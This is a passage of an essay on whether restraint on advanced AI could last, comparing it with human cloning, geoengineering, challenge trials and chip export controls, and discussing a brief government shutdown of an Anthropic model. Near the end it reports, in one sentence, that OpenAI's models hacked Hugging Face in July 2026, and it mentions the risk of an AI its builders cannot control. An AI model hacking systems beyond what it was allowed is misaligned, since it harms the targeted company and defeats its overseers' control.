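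Most of the public evidence about the safeguards comes from Anthropic, which weakens this account. The company reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This finding is reassuring about the model, but it makes the original shutdown harder to justify on safety grounds.

The security concern probably determined the conditions, while competition gave both sides a reason to settle them quickly. Competition did not simply force the government to retreat, because the pressure Bove describes fell mostly on Anthropic, which made the concessions. The cases show that the government can stop a model almost at once when its developer runs it on servers and complies. It remains unclear what officials would do about a dangerous flaw that took a year to fix, because Anthropic had a remedy in under three weeks.

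A country also loses less of its lead by stopping a release than by stopping research. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need six months to catch up during an American pause. Nineteen days is about a tenth of that, and Anthropic's engineers could presumably keep working on later models in the meantime. The ban on foreign employees might have made that work harder if it had lasted.

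### Pressure to adopt AI in the armed forces

The Pentagon, by contrast, has pushed for faster adoption. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to make the latest AI models available to the department within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". The government may therefore spend up to 30 days checking whether a model is dangerous, then aim to make it available to defense staff within 30 days of its release.

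Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The label was still in place when the Commerce Department acted in June. Axios' June *Scoop* (2026) observed that one part of the government was treating Anthropic as too dangerous for official use while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. By July the two sides had reached what Bove calls an "uneasy truce".

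The dispute shows how military demand can weaken a single company's restraint. A developer that sets limits risks losing the government's business to competitors. But the immediate result was that the armed forces lost access to some of the best models. The Pentagon accepted slower adoption of one company's products to establish that suppliers could not decide how it used AI.

The Pentagon had alternatives, including Google's Gemini. Its GenAI.mil platform offers Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff for unclassified work, according to Google Cloud, which supplies the software. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that users had built more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April 2026. That is about one agent for every 30 people with access, but it is weak evidence of how much work the agents do, since staff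 may have built many of them as experiments.

China has similar ambitions. In his report to the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and the party wants the armed forces largely modernised by 2035. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that uses AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The presentation is weak evidence that the armed forces use the vehicle, but each side's plans still give the other a reason to hurry. A Chinese developer would also probably find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse its government in public.

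### How the United States slows China

Security rivalry slows AI most persistently when one rival restricts the other. In October 2022 the United States barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The chipmaker Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, which Washington banned a year later. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

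American controls have therefore loosened at times under commercial pressure, but they have lasted more than four years in some form, partly because most of the harm falls on foreigners. A shutdown of Fable 5 hurt an American developer and its customers from the first hour. Chip controls hurt Nvidia, but most of the loss falls on Chinese companies, which have no vote in American elections. American officials can also tell themselves that the controls are helping their country win the race. Governments find it easier to withhold a technology from others than to give it up themselves, as was also the case with Britain's old bans on exporting machinery.

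Chinese laboratories got around US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because customs inspections cannot detect customers who use the chips remotely through a subsidiary.

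The effect on Chinese developers could be large. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm, but Chinese developers have long described chips as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

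The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

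Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At this rate, a site of that size could train a model that needs all of Colossus 2 today in about two and a half years, though the American site would presumably have grown by then too. Comparing two sites also doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and a developer can spread its work over several sites.

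The controls probably hold back development in China more than adoption. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's latest chips already handle a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A factory in Shenzhen can use an existing model on Chinese chips even if training the next one takes longer. The controls also push Chinese companies towards Huawei, as Beijing wants. The longer the controls last, the more experience Huawei gains and the less Washington can achieve by tightening them. Congress was nevertheless considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill in early December.

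China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for rare earths, metals that some chipmaking equipment requires, but it suspended the rules the next month as part of a trade truce. The United States and China therefore each have some power to slow the other's AI industry, and neither has used all of it.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are adopting Chinese AI. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, cheap to run and easy to adapt. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this adoption a security risk. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said a year earlier that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for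 customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models to replace them. Such a ban would slow adoption for contractors that had to switch to more expensive models. If the government also paid for good American alternatives, it might speed up adoption for everyone else.

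A ban would be harder to enforce than the order against Fable 5. Anthropic could withdraw its model in an evening because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of companies have copied onto their own machines. The chairs themselves warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. Officials would also have to rely on contractors to report which models they use, since a modified copy of Qwen inside a customer service program can be hard to recognise.

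## Why human cloning has not happened

Most delays to AI so far have lasted weeks or months. Human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person, has been delayed for much longer. Around 2000, many commentators thought it was inevitable, and most countries had no law against it. Scientists have since cloned human embryos and live monkeys. Yet there is no reliable evidence that anyone has produced a cloned baby, or has tried to since the technique began to work with human cells.

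### How cloning works

An ordinary embryo gets half its genes from an egg and half from a sperm. A cloned embryo gets nearly all of them from a single body cell. The method, somatic cell nuclear transfer, has five steps:

1. Remove the nucleus of an egg, which holds almost all of the egg's DNA.
2. Take a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the person or animal to copy.
3. Fuse that cell with the emptied egg, for example with a pulse of electricity.
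4. Stimulate the egg so that it starts dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
5. Transfer the embryo to a womb.

Research cloning leaves out the last step. Scientists grow the embryo for five or six days and then extract its stem cells, which can develop into any tissue.

A skin cell contains the genes for a whole body but has switched many of them off, and the egg has to reset them. If the reset is incomplete, the embryo or its placenta usually fails. The egg also keeps a little of its own DNA outside its nucleus, so a clone is normally a slightly less exact copy than an identical twin.

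The Roslin Institute in Scotland used 277 eggs to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult. According to *Pure Cloning*, a 2025 book by Takala and Häyry on the ethics of cloning, only 29 of the eggs grew into embryos fit to transfer. Dolly, born in July 1996, was the only lamb they produced.

Primates proved harder to clone. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) describes how Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs trying to clone embryos. The team obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 but never produced a baby monkey. In 2013 it cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them, helped in part by adding caffeine to the fluid in which the embryos grew. Other scientists repeated this with cells from adults the next year, but neither they nor Mitalipov's team transferred an embryo to a woman.

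In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. The team had used cells from a monkey fetus and 127 eggs, and its attempts with an adult's cells had failed, Courthouse News reported. Anyone who wants to clone a person presumably wants to copy somebody already born. A year later the Shanghai scientists cloned a gene-edited macaque that was already born, as they describe in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*.

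Rhesus monkeys, a related species, took even longer to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, transferred 484 cloned embryos to 96 surrogate mothers. One baby was born, and it died within a day. They then replaced the outer, placenta-forming cells of cloned embryos with those of normally fertilised embryos. This produced a healthy male that lived for more than two years.

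| Attempt | Cloned embryos transferred | Live births | Births per embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Macaques from a gene-edited monkey, 2019 | 325 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method | 484 | 1 (died within a day) | 0.2% |
| Rhesus monkeys, new placental cells | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The last figure overstates the new method's success, because the team started with 113 cloned embryos to get the 11 it transferred. The rate for all 113 was 0.9%. The other three monkey attempts led to 44 pregnancies and only eight births.

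### Predictions and false claims

In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human being. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Karpf found the same confidence throughout the technology magazine Wired's coverage from 1997 to 2002. On its February 2001 cover, Wired promised that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of one biotechnology company told the magazine that somebody had surely done it already, because it was so easy.

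Wired reasoned, plausibly, that because rich eccentrics and grieving parents wanted clones, someone would supply them, in secret if necessary. If one government banned the work, a private laboratory or another country would do it instead.

Several people said they were trying to clone a human. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, two fertility doctors, said they would produce a clone within two years. Both later claimed to have started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens told them to clone people, founded a company called Clonaid. After the FDA, the US drug regulator, stopped its work at a laboratory in West Virginia, the company moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl, Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It never let outsiders compare a child's DNA with the supposed donor's,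 a simple test that would have shown whether the child was a clone.

Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist with a respected laboratory, reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results.

As of September 2026, there was no scientific evidence of a human clone, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026). A secret clone is still possible, because a doctor who examined the child would see nothing unusual without the donor's DNA for comparison.

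### What the law forbids

In June 2004 fewer than 30 of the world's 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. By November 2007 more than 50 had done so, as Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reported. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, from a group that campaigns for such laws, gives a figure of about 60. These counts are only roughly comparable because their authors may define a ban differently. *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, found that India had only guidelines against reproductive cloning, and that Israel had a temporary ban. (Israel has since extended it to May 2028.)

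Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea all ban reproductive cloning. In Germany, anyone who creates a cloned embryo can go to prison for up to five years. In November 2001 a court ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloning, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days later. China permits research cloning, but since March 2021 anyone who implants a cloned human embryo has risked up to seven years in prison.

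Governments failed to agree on a worldwide ban, even though nearly all opposed cloning babies. In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against it. The United States, Spain, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban research cloning too, because it destroys embryos. States that hoped the research would lead to new treatments refused. Lorenzi reports in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that sixty-three science academies asked for a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but neither side would give way.

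After four years, the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide what that covers. On 8 March 2005, 84 states voted for the declaration, 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Many of the states that did not support it objected that it linked research cloning with reproductive cloning, according to a paper from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. UNESCO's committees then debated a treaty from 2008 to 2011 and gave up. By 2015 they largely agreed that the world needed a ban, but made no practical progress towards one.

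A binding European agreement, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that had ratified it by November 2025 and nine, including France and Italy, that had only signed. Britain and Germany never signed, although their own laws ban the practice.

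The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning because Congress, like the UN, couldn't agree on whether to ban cloning for research as well. In February 2003 the House of Representatives passed a ban on both. It rejected an alternative that would have banned only reproductive cloning, for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The Senate never passed the House's bill, and *Cloning Policy in the United States*, published by The New Atlantis, records similar failures before and after it. Since the 1990s a budget rule called the Dickey Amendment has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but it doesn't apply to private money.

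About 15 states have their own bans. New York and Texas have none, and Louisiana let its ban expire. The FDA says nobody may clone a person anywhere in the country without its permission, although some lawyers doubt it has this power.

People have held back from cloning humans even where no law forbids it. When about 50 countries had bans, some 140 did not. Many of those 140 lacked the necessary laboratories, but a rich client could have paid to build one.

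### Greely's puzzle

In the years after Dolly, several people and groups, including Richard Seed and Clonaid, promised a cloned baby, though nobody could yet clone even a human embryo. After 2013, when scientists could, the promises stopped. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, pointed out in 2020 that this was odd. The laws had barely changed, so they could not explain it. There were still grieving parents and scientists eager for fame, and there were more egotistical billionaires than before. Asked why nobody was making such promises anymore, Greely's own answer was "I wish I knew."

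Human cloning may not have happened because hardly anybody wants a clone. Most Americans oppose reproductive cloning, and their views have changed little over time, according to the Genetics and Public Policy Center's *Cloning*, which draws on a 2004 survey of 4,834 people. A clone is also less attractive than it sounds. A billionaire who cloned himself at 60 would get a baby with no memory of his life, who would turn 20 when he was 80. Parents who cloned a dead child would get that child's identical twin, born later. Greely would like to think the public learned this from experts, but he doubts it.

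Some people pay companies to clone their pet dogs, and a leading polo team rides cloned ponies. If only one adult in a million wanted a human clone, that would be more than 5,000 people, and a first attempt needs just one. Low demand can explain why there is no human cloning industry, but it does not explain well why there has been no known attempt.

Infertile couples could have formed a much larger market, but most of them have better options. A man with very few sperm can often father a child if a doctor injects one sperm directly into an egg, and donors can help many others. BioEdge reported that Alison Murdoch, whose team in Newcastle had cloned a human embryo, opposed a ban on reproductive cloning but saw no good clinical need for it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) also met with indignation when the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but it offered many infertile couples a child, and the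 indignation faded.

Scientists also lost their main reason to perfect the technique. Around 2006 and 2007, researchers learned to turn skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. This is much easier than research cloning, so fewer laboratories had reason to practise the steps that a cloning clinic would need.

Cell reprogramming also gives the rich another way to pursue long life. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who spends heavily on trying not to age, said that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explained that he had only had some of his cells reprogrammed. Johnson is close to the customer Wired imagined, and he wanted replacement tissue.

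### The risk to mothers and children

If each cloned embryo had a 2.5% chance of leading to a birth in women, as it did in the macaques in 2018, a doctor would need 28 embryos for an even chance of one baby and 91 for a 90% chance. At the rate of the first rhesus attempt, an even chance would take more than 300 embryos. Nobody knows which species better predicts the success rate in humans.

A billionaire could afford the surrogates. If each one cost $100,000 and carried one embryo, 91 of them would cost about $9 million. But the billionaire would have to recruit dozens of women, most of whom would never become pregnant. Several might miscarry, some well into pregnancy. Keeping all of them quiet would be hard. If a baby were born with failing organs, everybody would know that the billionaire's decision had caused it.

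Langlois found that even supporters of human cloning mostly agreed that trying it would be unethical given these dangers. But Takala and Häyry expect the technique to become safe enough to test eventually, citing a 2020 study that found no signs of abnormal development in cloned macaques. Liao and colleagues' results in rhesus monkeys suggest that this could take a long time. They found overgrown and calcified placentas in cloned pregnancies, and their remedy uses up a second embryo for each one it repairs, which would be a serious objection for anyone who thinks embryos deserve protection.

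### Who could do it and who would

Karpf thinks the predictions failed because they relied on a lone genius who breaks the rules. A real attempt would need a team. At an American university, its members would have to deceive the board that reviews research on people and falsify their annual reports. If anyone found out, the university would dismiss them all, and the younger ones might never find another post. They would take this risk for an experiment that would probably fail.

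The leading cloning scientists have shown no wish to clone a human. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, supported a ban. Mu-ming Poo, who spoke for the Shanghai team in 2018, said the monkeys showed that human cloning was possible in theory, but that his group did not intend to try it.

The people most willing to clone a human had much less to lose, but they lacked the skill. Seed seems to have done nothing after his announcement, and Clonaid never showed that it could clone even a mouse. A rich client could hire surrogates and rent a clinic, but would struggle to recruit one of the few teams with experience of cloning primates. Danger, scarce skill and professional disgrace together explain the lack of serious attempts better than low demand or the law does.

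Technical difficulty doesn't fully solve Greely's puzzle, because he was most surprised that nobody even announced a plan to clone a human, and an announcement takes no skill. Clonaid may have discouraged such announcements by claiming 14 cloned babies without proof, after which journalists would immediately ask the next claimant for a DNA test.

### Philosophers who defend cloning

Some of the opposition might disappear if cloning became safe. The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg argued in 1966 that cloning could help improve the human race. The theologian Paul Ramsey objected that it would turn reproduction into manufacturing, while another theologian, Joseph Fletcher, welcomed it as an escape from the genetic lottery. In 1982 the philosopher Ruth Chadwick examined the main objections, including that cloning is unnatural, plays God and violates a person's right to be unique,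 and rejected many of them. The British bioethicist John Harris said in 2007 that the only arguments against reproductive cloning that held up were about safety.

Defenders of human cloning appeal mainly to reproductive freedom. They argue that if adults may have children through IVF or with donor sperm, the state needs a strong reason to forbid another method. Few people think identical twins are worse off for sharing their genes, which weakens the usual objection that a clone would suffer from having somebody else's genes.

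But twins grow up together, whereas a clone would know how the earlier life had gone, including perhaps which illness ended it, and the parents might expect the clone to repeat it. That worry is reasonable, but ambitious parents put similar pressure on ordinary children, and the law does not stop them from having children. In 2011, some members of UNESCO's ethics committee were unconvinced by this kind of objection, and their doubts helped to stop the proposed treaty.

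Takala and Häyry try to separate cloning from genetic enhancement, because they think mixing the two has confused the debate. An unenhanced clone would be no stronger or cleverer than the original person, so fears of a genetic elite do not apply. They suggest that the public might get used to cloning as it did to IVF. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people came to accept IVF after it gave healthy babies to couples who badly wanted them. Cloning has produced no such babies, and few couples badly want a cloned child.

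### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had broken a closely related taboo by editing human embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born, and a third child followed some months later. Other scientists condemned the work as dangerous and medically unnecessary. His university dismissed him, and at the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

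He Jiankui's case suggests that the threat of professional disgrace is not enough to prevent such experiments. He had a good post and a career to lose, and he still found colleagues to help him. But his project was much easier than cloning. He edited embryos that had been fertilised by sperm in the usual way, so they were far more likely than cloned embryos to become babies, and he needed only a handful of couples. He could also present the work as preventing disease, while cloning is harder to justify.

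The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* reports that some advocates of cloning had hoped opposition would weaken once a clone existed. When the first gene-edited babies were born, opposition grew instead, at least initially. China added both gene-edited and cloned embryos to its criminal law in 2021. The center's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that, in a 2020 survey of 106 countries, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. No scientist has shown that they have repeated the experiment that produced the first gene-edited babies.

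That norm is now under more pressure than the one against cloning. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up founded by Cathy Tie, is testing its technology on cells and wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 for similar research. In June 2026, news that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage led others to worry that it would "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

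These companies work openly and promise to establish safety first, which makes them harder to dismiss than He Jiankui. Most people also understand their medical purpose, although many at-risk couples can already avoid passing on a disease by testing their embryos and choosing a healthy one. No company has made a comparable public case for cloning a person.

Research on cloning itself continues, mostly in animals. In November 2025, *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* reported that 14.5% of the study's cloned embryos from marmosets, a small monkey, had reached the stage at which scientists could take stem cells. The scientists were not trying to produce baby marmosets.

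Mitalipov's team came closer to human reproduction that autumn. As in cloning, it put the nuclei of skin cells into human eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, but it then made the eggs discard half of their chromosomes and fertilised them with sperm. An embryo made this way has two genetic parents, so it is not a clone. About 9% of the 82 eggs developed for roughly six days, all with chromosome errors, and the team transferred none of them to a womb. If the method ever becomes safe, a woman without eggs of her own could have a child genetically related to both her and her partner. This would remove one of the few medical reasons for cloning, though fertility clinics would also learn the first three steps of cloning by using the method.

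## Whether restraint on AI could last as long as restraint on cloning

Scientists first took stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and 13 years later there is no reliable evidence of a cloned child. To match that record, some kind of AI would have to stay unbuilt or unused for at least 13 years after developers learned to make it. It is too late to restrict chatbots in this way, since more than a billion people already use AI, but governments could in principle restrict some more advanced systems as they restricted cloning.

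| Feature | Human reproductive cloning | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Small, since few people want a clone | Large and growing |
| Military value | None | Possibly decisive |
| Existing users | None | More than a billion, for ordinary AI |
| Capable actors | A few teams that have cloned primates | A few companies, with others months behind |
| Visibility of violations | A DNA test can prove one, if anybody suspects it | Data centres are easy to see, but their work is not |
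| Who suffers from failure | Surrogate mothers and the child | Users, bystanders or, at worst, everyone |
| Substitutes | IVF, donors, reprogrammed cells | Human workers, older or more specialised AI |
| Moral revulsion | Strong and stable | Widespread worry, but daily use |
| Clear line | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb | None that developers agree on |

AI differs from cloning most in its profits, military value and existing users, all of which make it harder to restrain. Armies had no need for clones, which would take 18 years to grow into soldiers, but a government that gives up advanced AI may fear for its survival. Banning cloning also took nothing away from anybody, whereas banning AI that is already in use would disrupt people's work and threaten revenue that companies could spend on fighting the ban.

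AI also becomes easier to build over time, while cloning primates has stayed very difficult. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall about 1.6 million-fold in 13 years. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to train would then take about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip could perform in roughly two days. Nobody knows whether algorithms can improve that fast for so long. But even a factor of three every two years would cut the requirement more than 1,000-fold, and many more people would then have to refrain from building the AI than at the start.

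Restraint on AI might also have to be more complete than restraint on cloning. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a norm that nearly everyone obeyed would not be enough. A rogue doctor who cloned a child would harm a few people, and the norm against cloning could survive, as the norm against gene-edited babies has so far.

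Other features favour restraint on AI. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, while a cloning clinic could fit in a few rooms. A billionaire who ordered a clone would risk other people's health, but leaders who built an AI they could not control might be among its victims. Leaders who believe in the danger therefore have a selfish reason to hold back.

### Inevitable technologies that never came

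The best argument for the comparison is that people confidently said the same things about both technologies. In 1998 Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel said technological changes were inevitable and added, "Stopping them is not an option." Karpf quotes him alongside Richard Seed, who said that someone else would clone a human if he did not. Karpf sees the same reasoning in Sam Altman's suggestion that someone else will build AGI if OpenAI doesn't. He thinks calling a technology "inevitable" changes the question from whether people should build it to when they will.

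The failure of the cloning predictions shows that a technology can be legal in many countries and attractive to some very rich people and still not arrive, though it doesn't follow that predictions about AI will also fail.

Cloning also shows that a norm can hold without a complete treaty, partly because the few people with the skill to clone a human would have risked their careers by doing it. Frontier AI depends on skilled people too. If most of them considered it disgraceful to build a certain kind of system, a company would struggle to hire people to build it.

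AI researchers are now a long way from the kind of restraint scientists have shown on cloning. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not promise to refuse any work, and the profession still rewards people most for making models more capable.

Karpf's own explanation of why nobody cloned a human counts against comparing cloning with AI. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning research after Dolly, and Karpf argues that private investors rarely pay for basic science until most of the scientific uncertainty has gone. AI companies, however, have been able to raise private money. Korzekwa noted in 2023 that Microsoft had recently put $10 billion into OpenAI, and the industry has since raised far more.

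### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

The temptation to clone people was weak, so restraint on cloning is weak evidence about whether people can resist a stronger temptation. Korzekwa summarised three case studies by his AI Impacts colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which the potential gains were much larger.

No country has tried geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the planet to counteract climate change, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

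Opponents stopped geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006 a taboo discouraged scientists from writing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. After the taboo ended, most climate scientists still opposed it, so public agencies rarely funded research. Environmental groups also campaigned against individual experiments. Scientists planned two outdoor tests between 2010 and early 2023 and carried out neither. Governments were reluctant to act without evidence that the method was safe, and scientists could not gather that evidence without experiments.

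Opponents of AI can't repeat this, because the field already has a vast body of research and many people have built careers in it. Korzekwa gives that as a reason to doubt that a taboo would work.

Restraint on geoengineering may also prove to be a delay. Korzekwa was not surprised that nobody had deployed it, since the particles would cool the climate within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. Governments can therefore wait. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025), people increasingly present it as an emergency remedy. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments in climate cooling.

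In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then infect them on purpose. Such a trial takes about two months, while in an ordinary trial researchers must wait for people to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts' second *Resisted Technological Temptation* study (2023) describes how ethics committees slowed challenge trials without ending them. Committees have approved dozens, for diseases such as malaria and cholera. During the covid pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered, but scientists ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

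AI Impacts' own figures cast doubt on its estimate that challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but AI Impacts says preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and at best eight. If researchers had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Researchers could have saved much time only by skipping the preparation and exposing volunteers directly to sick people.

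Practical reasons may also explain part of the restraint. A researcher planning an American covid challenge trial told the Pulitzer Center that the programme was "in limbo" after ordinary trials had succeeded. Officials had less reason to infect volunteers once they had working vaccines.

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that it's unclear who could have collected the gains. The benefits of a cooler planet would be spread across the world, and AI Impacts estimates that even a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, a small fraction of the total. An AI company, by contrast, can charge its customers. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and the industry's revenues since then support that expectation. The case studies therefore show that people can forgo a large benefit to the world, but they are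 much weaker evidence that a company or country will forgo a large benefit to itself.

### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, compiled a much longer list of cases of technological restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet.

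Maas thinks such lists are too short. Many abandoned projects left no public record, and people may not realise that a technology they have never seen was once a serious option. Historians may also assume that a state gave up a technology because it would not have worked, when officials were worried about risks or treaty commitments. People also remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control better than technologies that were never built.

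He does not conclude that restraint on AI would be easy. He names three features that seem to have helped in the past and that AI lacks or has only weakly:

- The project was long, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way.
- One institution controlled the technology.
- The public disliked it.

AI has moved further from the first two since 2022. Companies now sell each new model while they develop the next, and several companies in two rival countries compete at the frontier. Public dislike of AI is now much stronger.

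### How the choice of cases misleads

Calculating how often restraint succeeds requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Thirty successes would be a 75% success rate if people had tried to restrain 40 technologies, but only 5% if they had tried to restrain 600. Maas shows that the count of successes is probably too low, but the number of attempts is also unknown, and people can forget failed attempts too. For example, few people now remember that many commentators once condemned IVF.

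Restraint on cloning has lasted, so choosing it as the comparison favors the conclusion that restraint on AI could last too. Someone who compared AI with IVF instead would expect opposition to fade as people saw the benefits.

Some entries on Maas's list of restrained technologies may not be examples of restraint. He includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which worried people but were also expensive, and a programme to develop "machines that think" at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which ended it in the early 1990s. An observer in 2000 could have called thinking machines an abandoned technology, but today that looks like a delay of about 30 years. Restraint on human cloning could also turn out to be a delay if somebody produces a cloned child.

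The opposite error is to consider only technologies that now exist. All of them overcame whatever resistance they met, so progress looks unstoppable. A fair test would list the technologies that seemed tempting at some past date, before anyone knew the outcome, and count how many were eventually built. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts has done that, so their cases can show that restraint is possible but not how likely it is.

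### Events that start or end restraint

Restraint has often begun with deaths or a scandal. In 1900 the US Army doctor Walter Reed had mosquitoes bite volunteers to show that they carried yellow fever. Deaths in the yellow fever experiments caused an outcry. Those deaths and questionable practices in later trials had what PharmaVoice calls "a chilling effect" on challenge trials, which deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. In the early 1970s Americans learned of several unethical studies, including one in which researchers had infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. Congress responded in 1974 by passing the law that created today's ethics committees.

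Opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite such events decades later. Korzekwa isn't sure how much the events caused the opposition and how much they just gave opponents a memorable example.

Cloning shows that a scientific success can also prompt governments to restrain a technology, even if nobody has been hurt. The birth of Dolly the sheep made a cloned child seem possible, and governments acted before anyone could attempt one.

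AI has already had some alarming incidents. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission demanded explanations and calls for a slowdown grew louder, but no government banned anything. The victim was a company, and an accident that killed identifiable people would probably have a much larger political effect, although it might lead to rules for one product rather than for AI in general.

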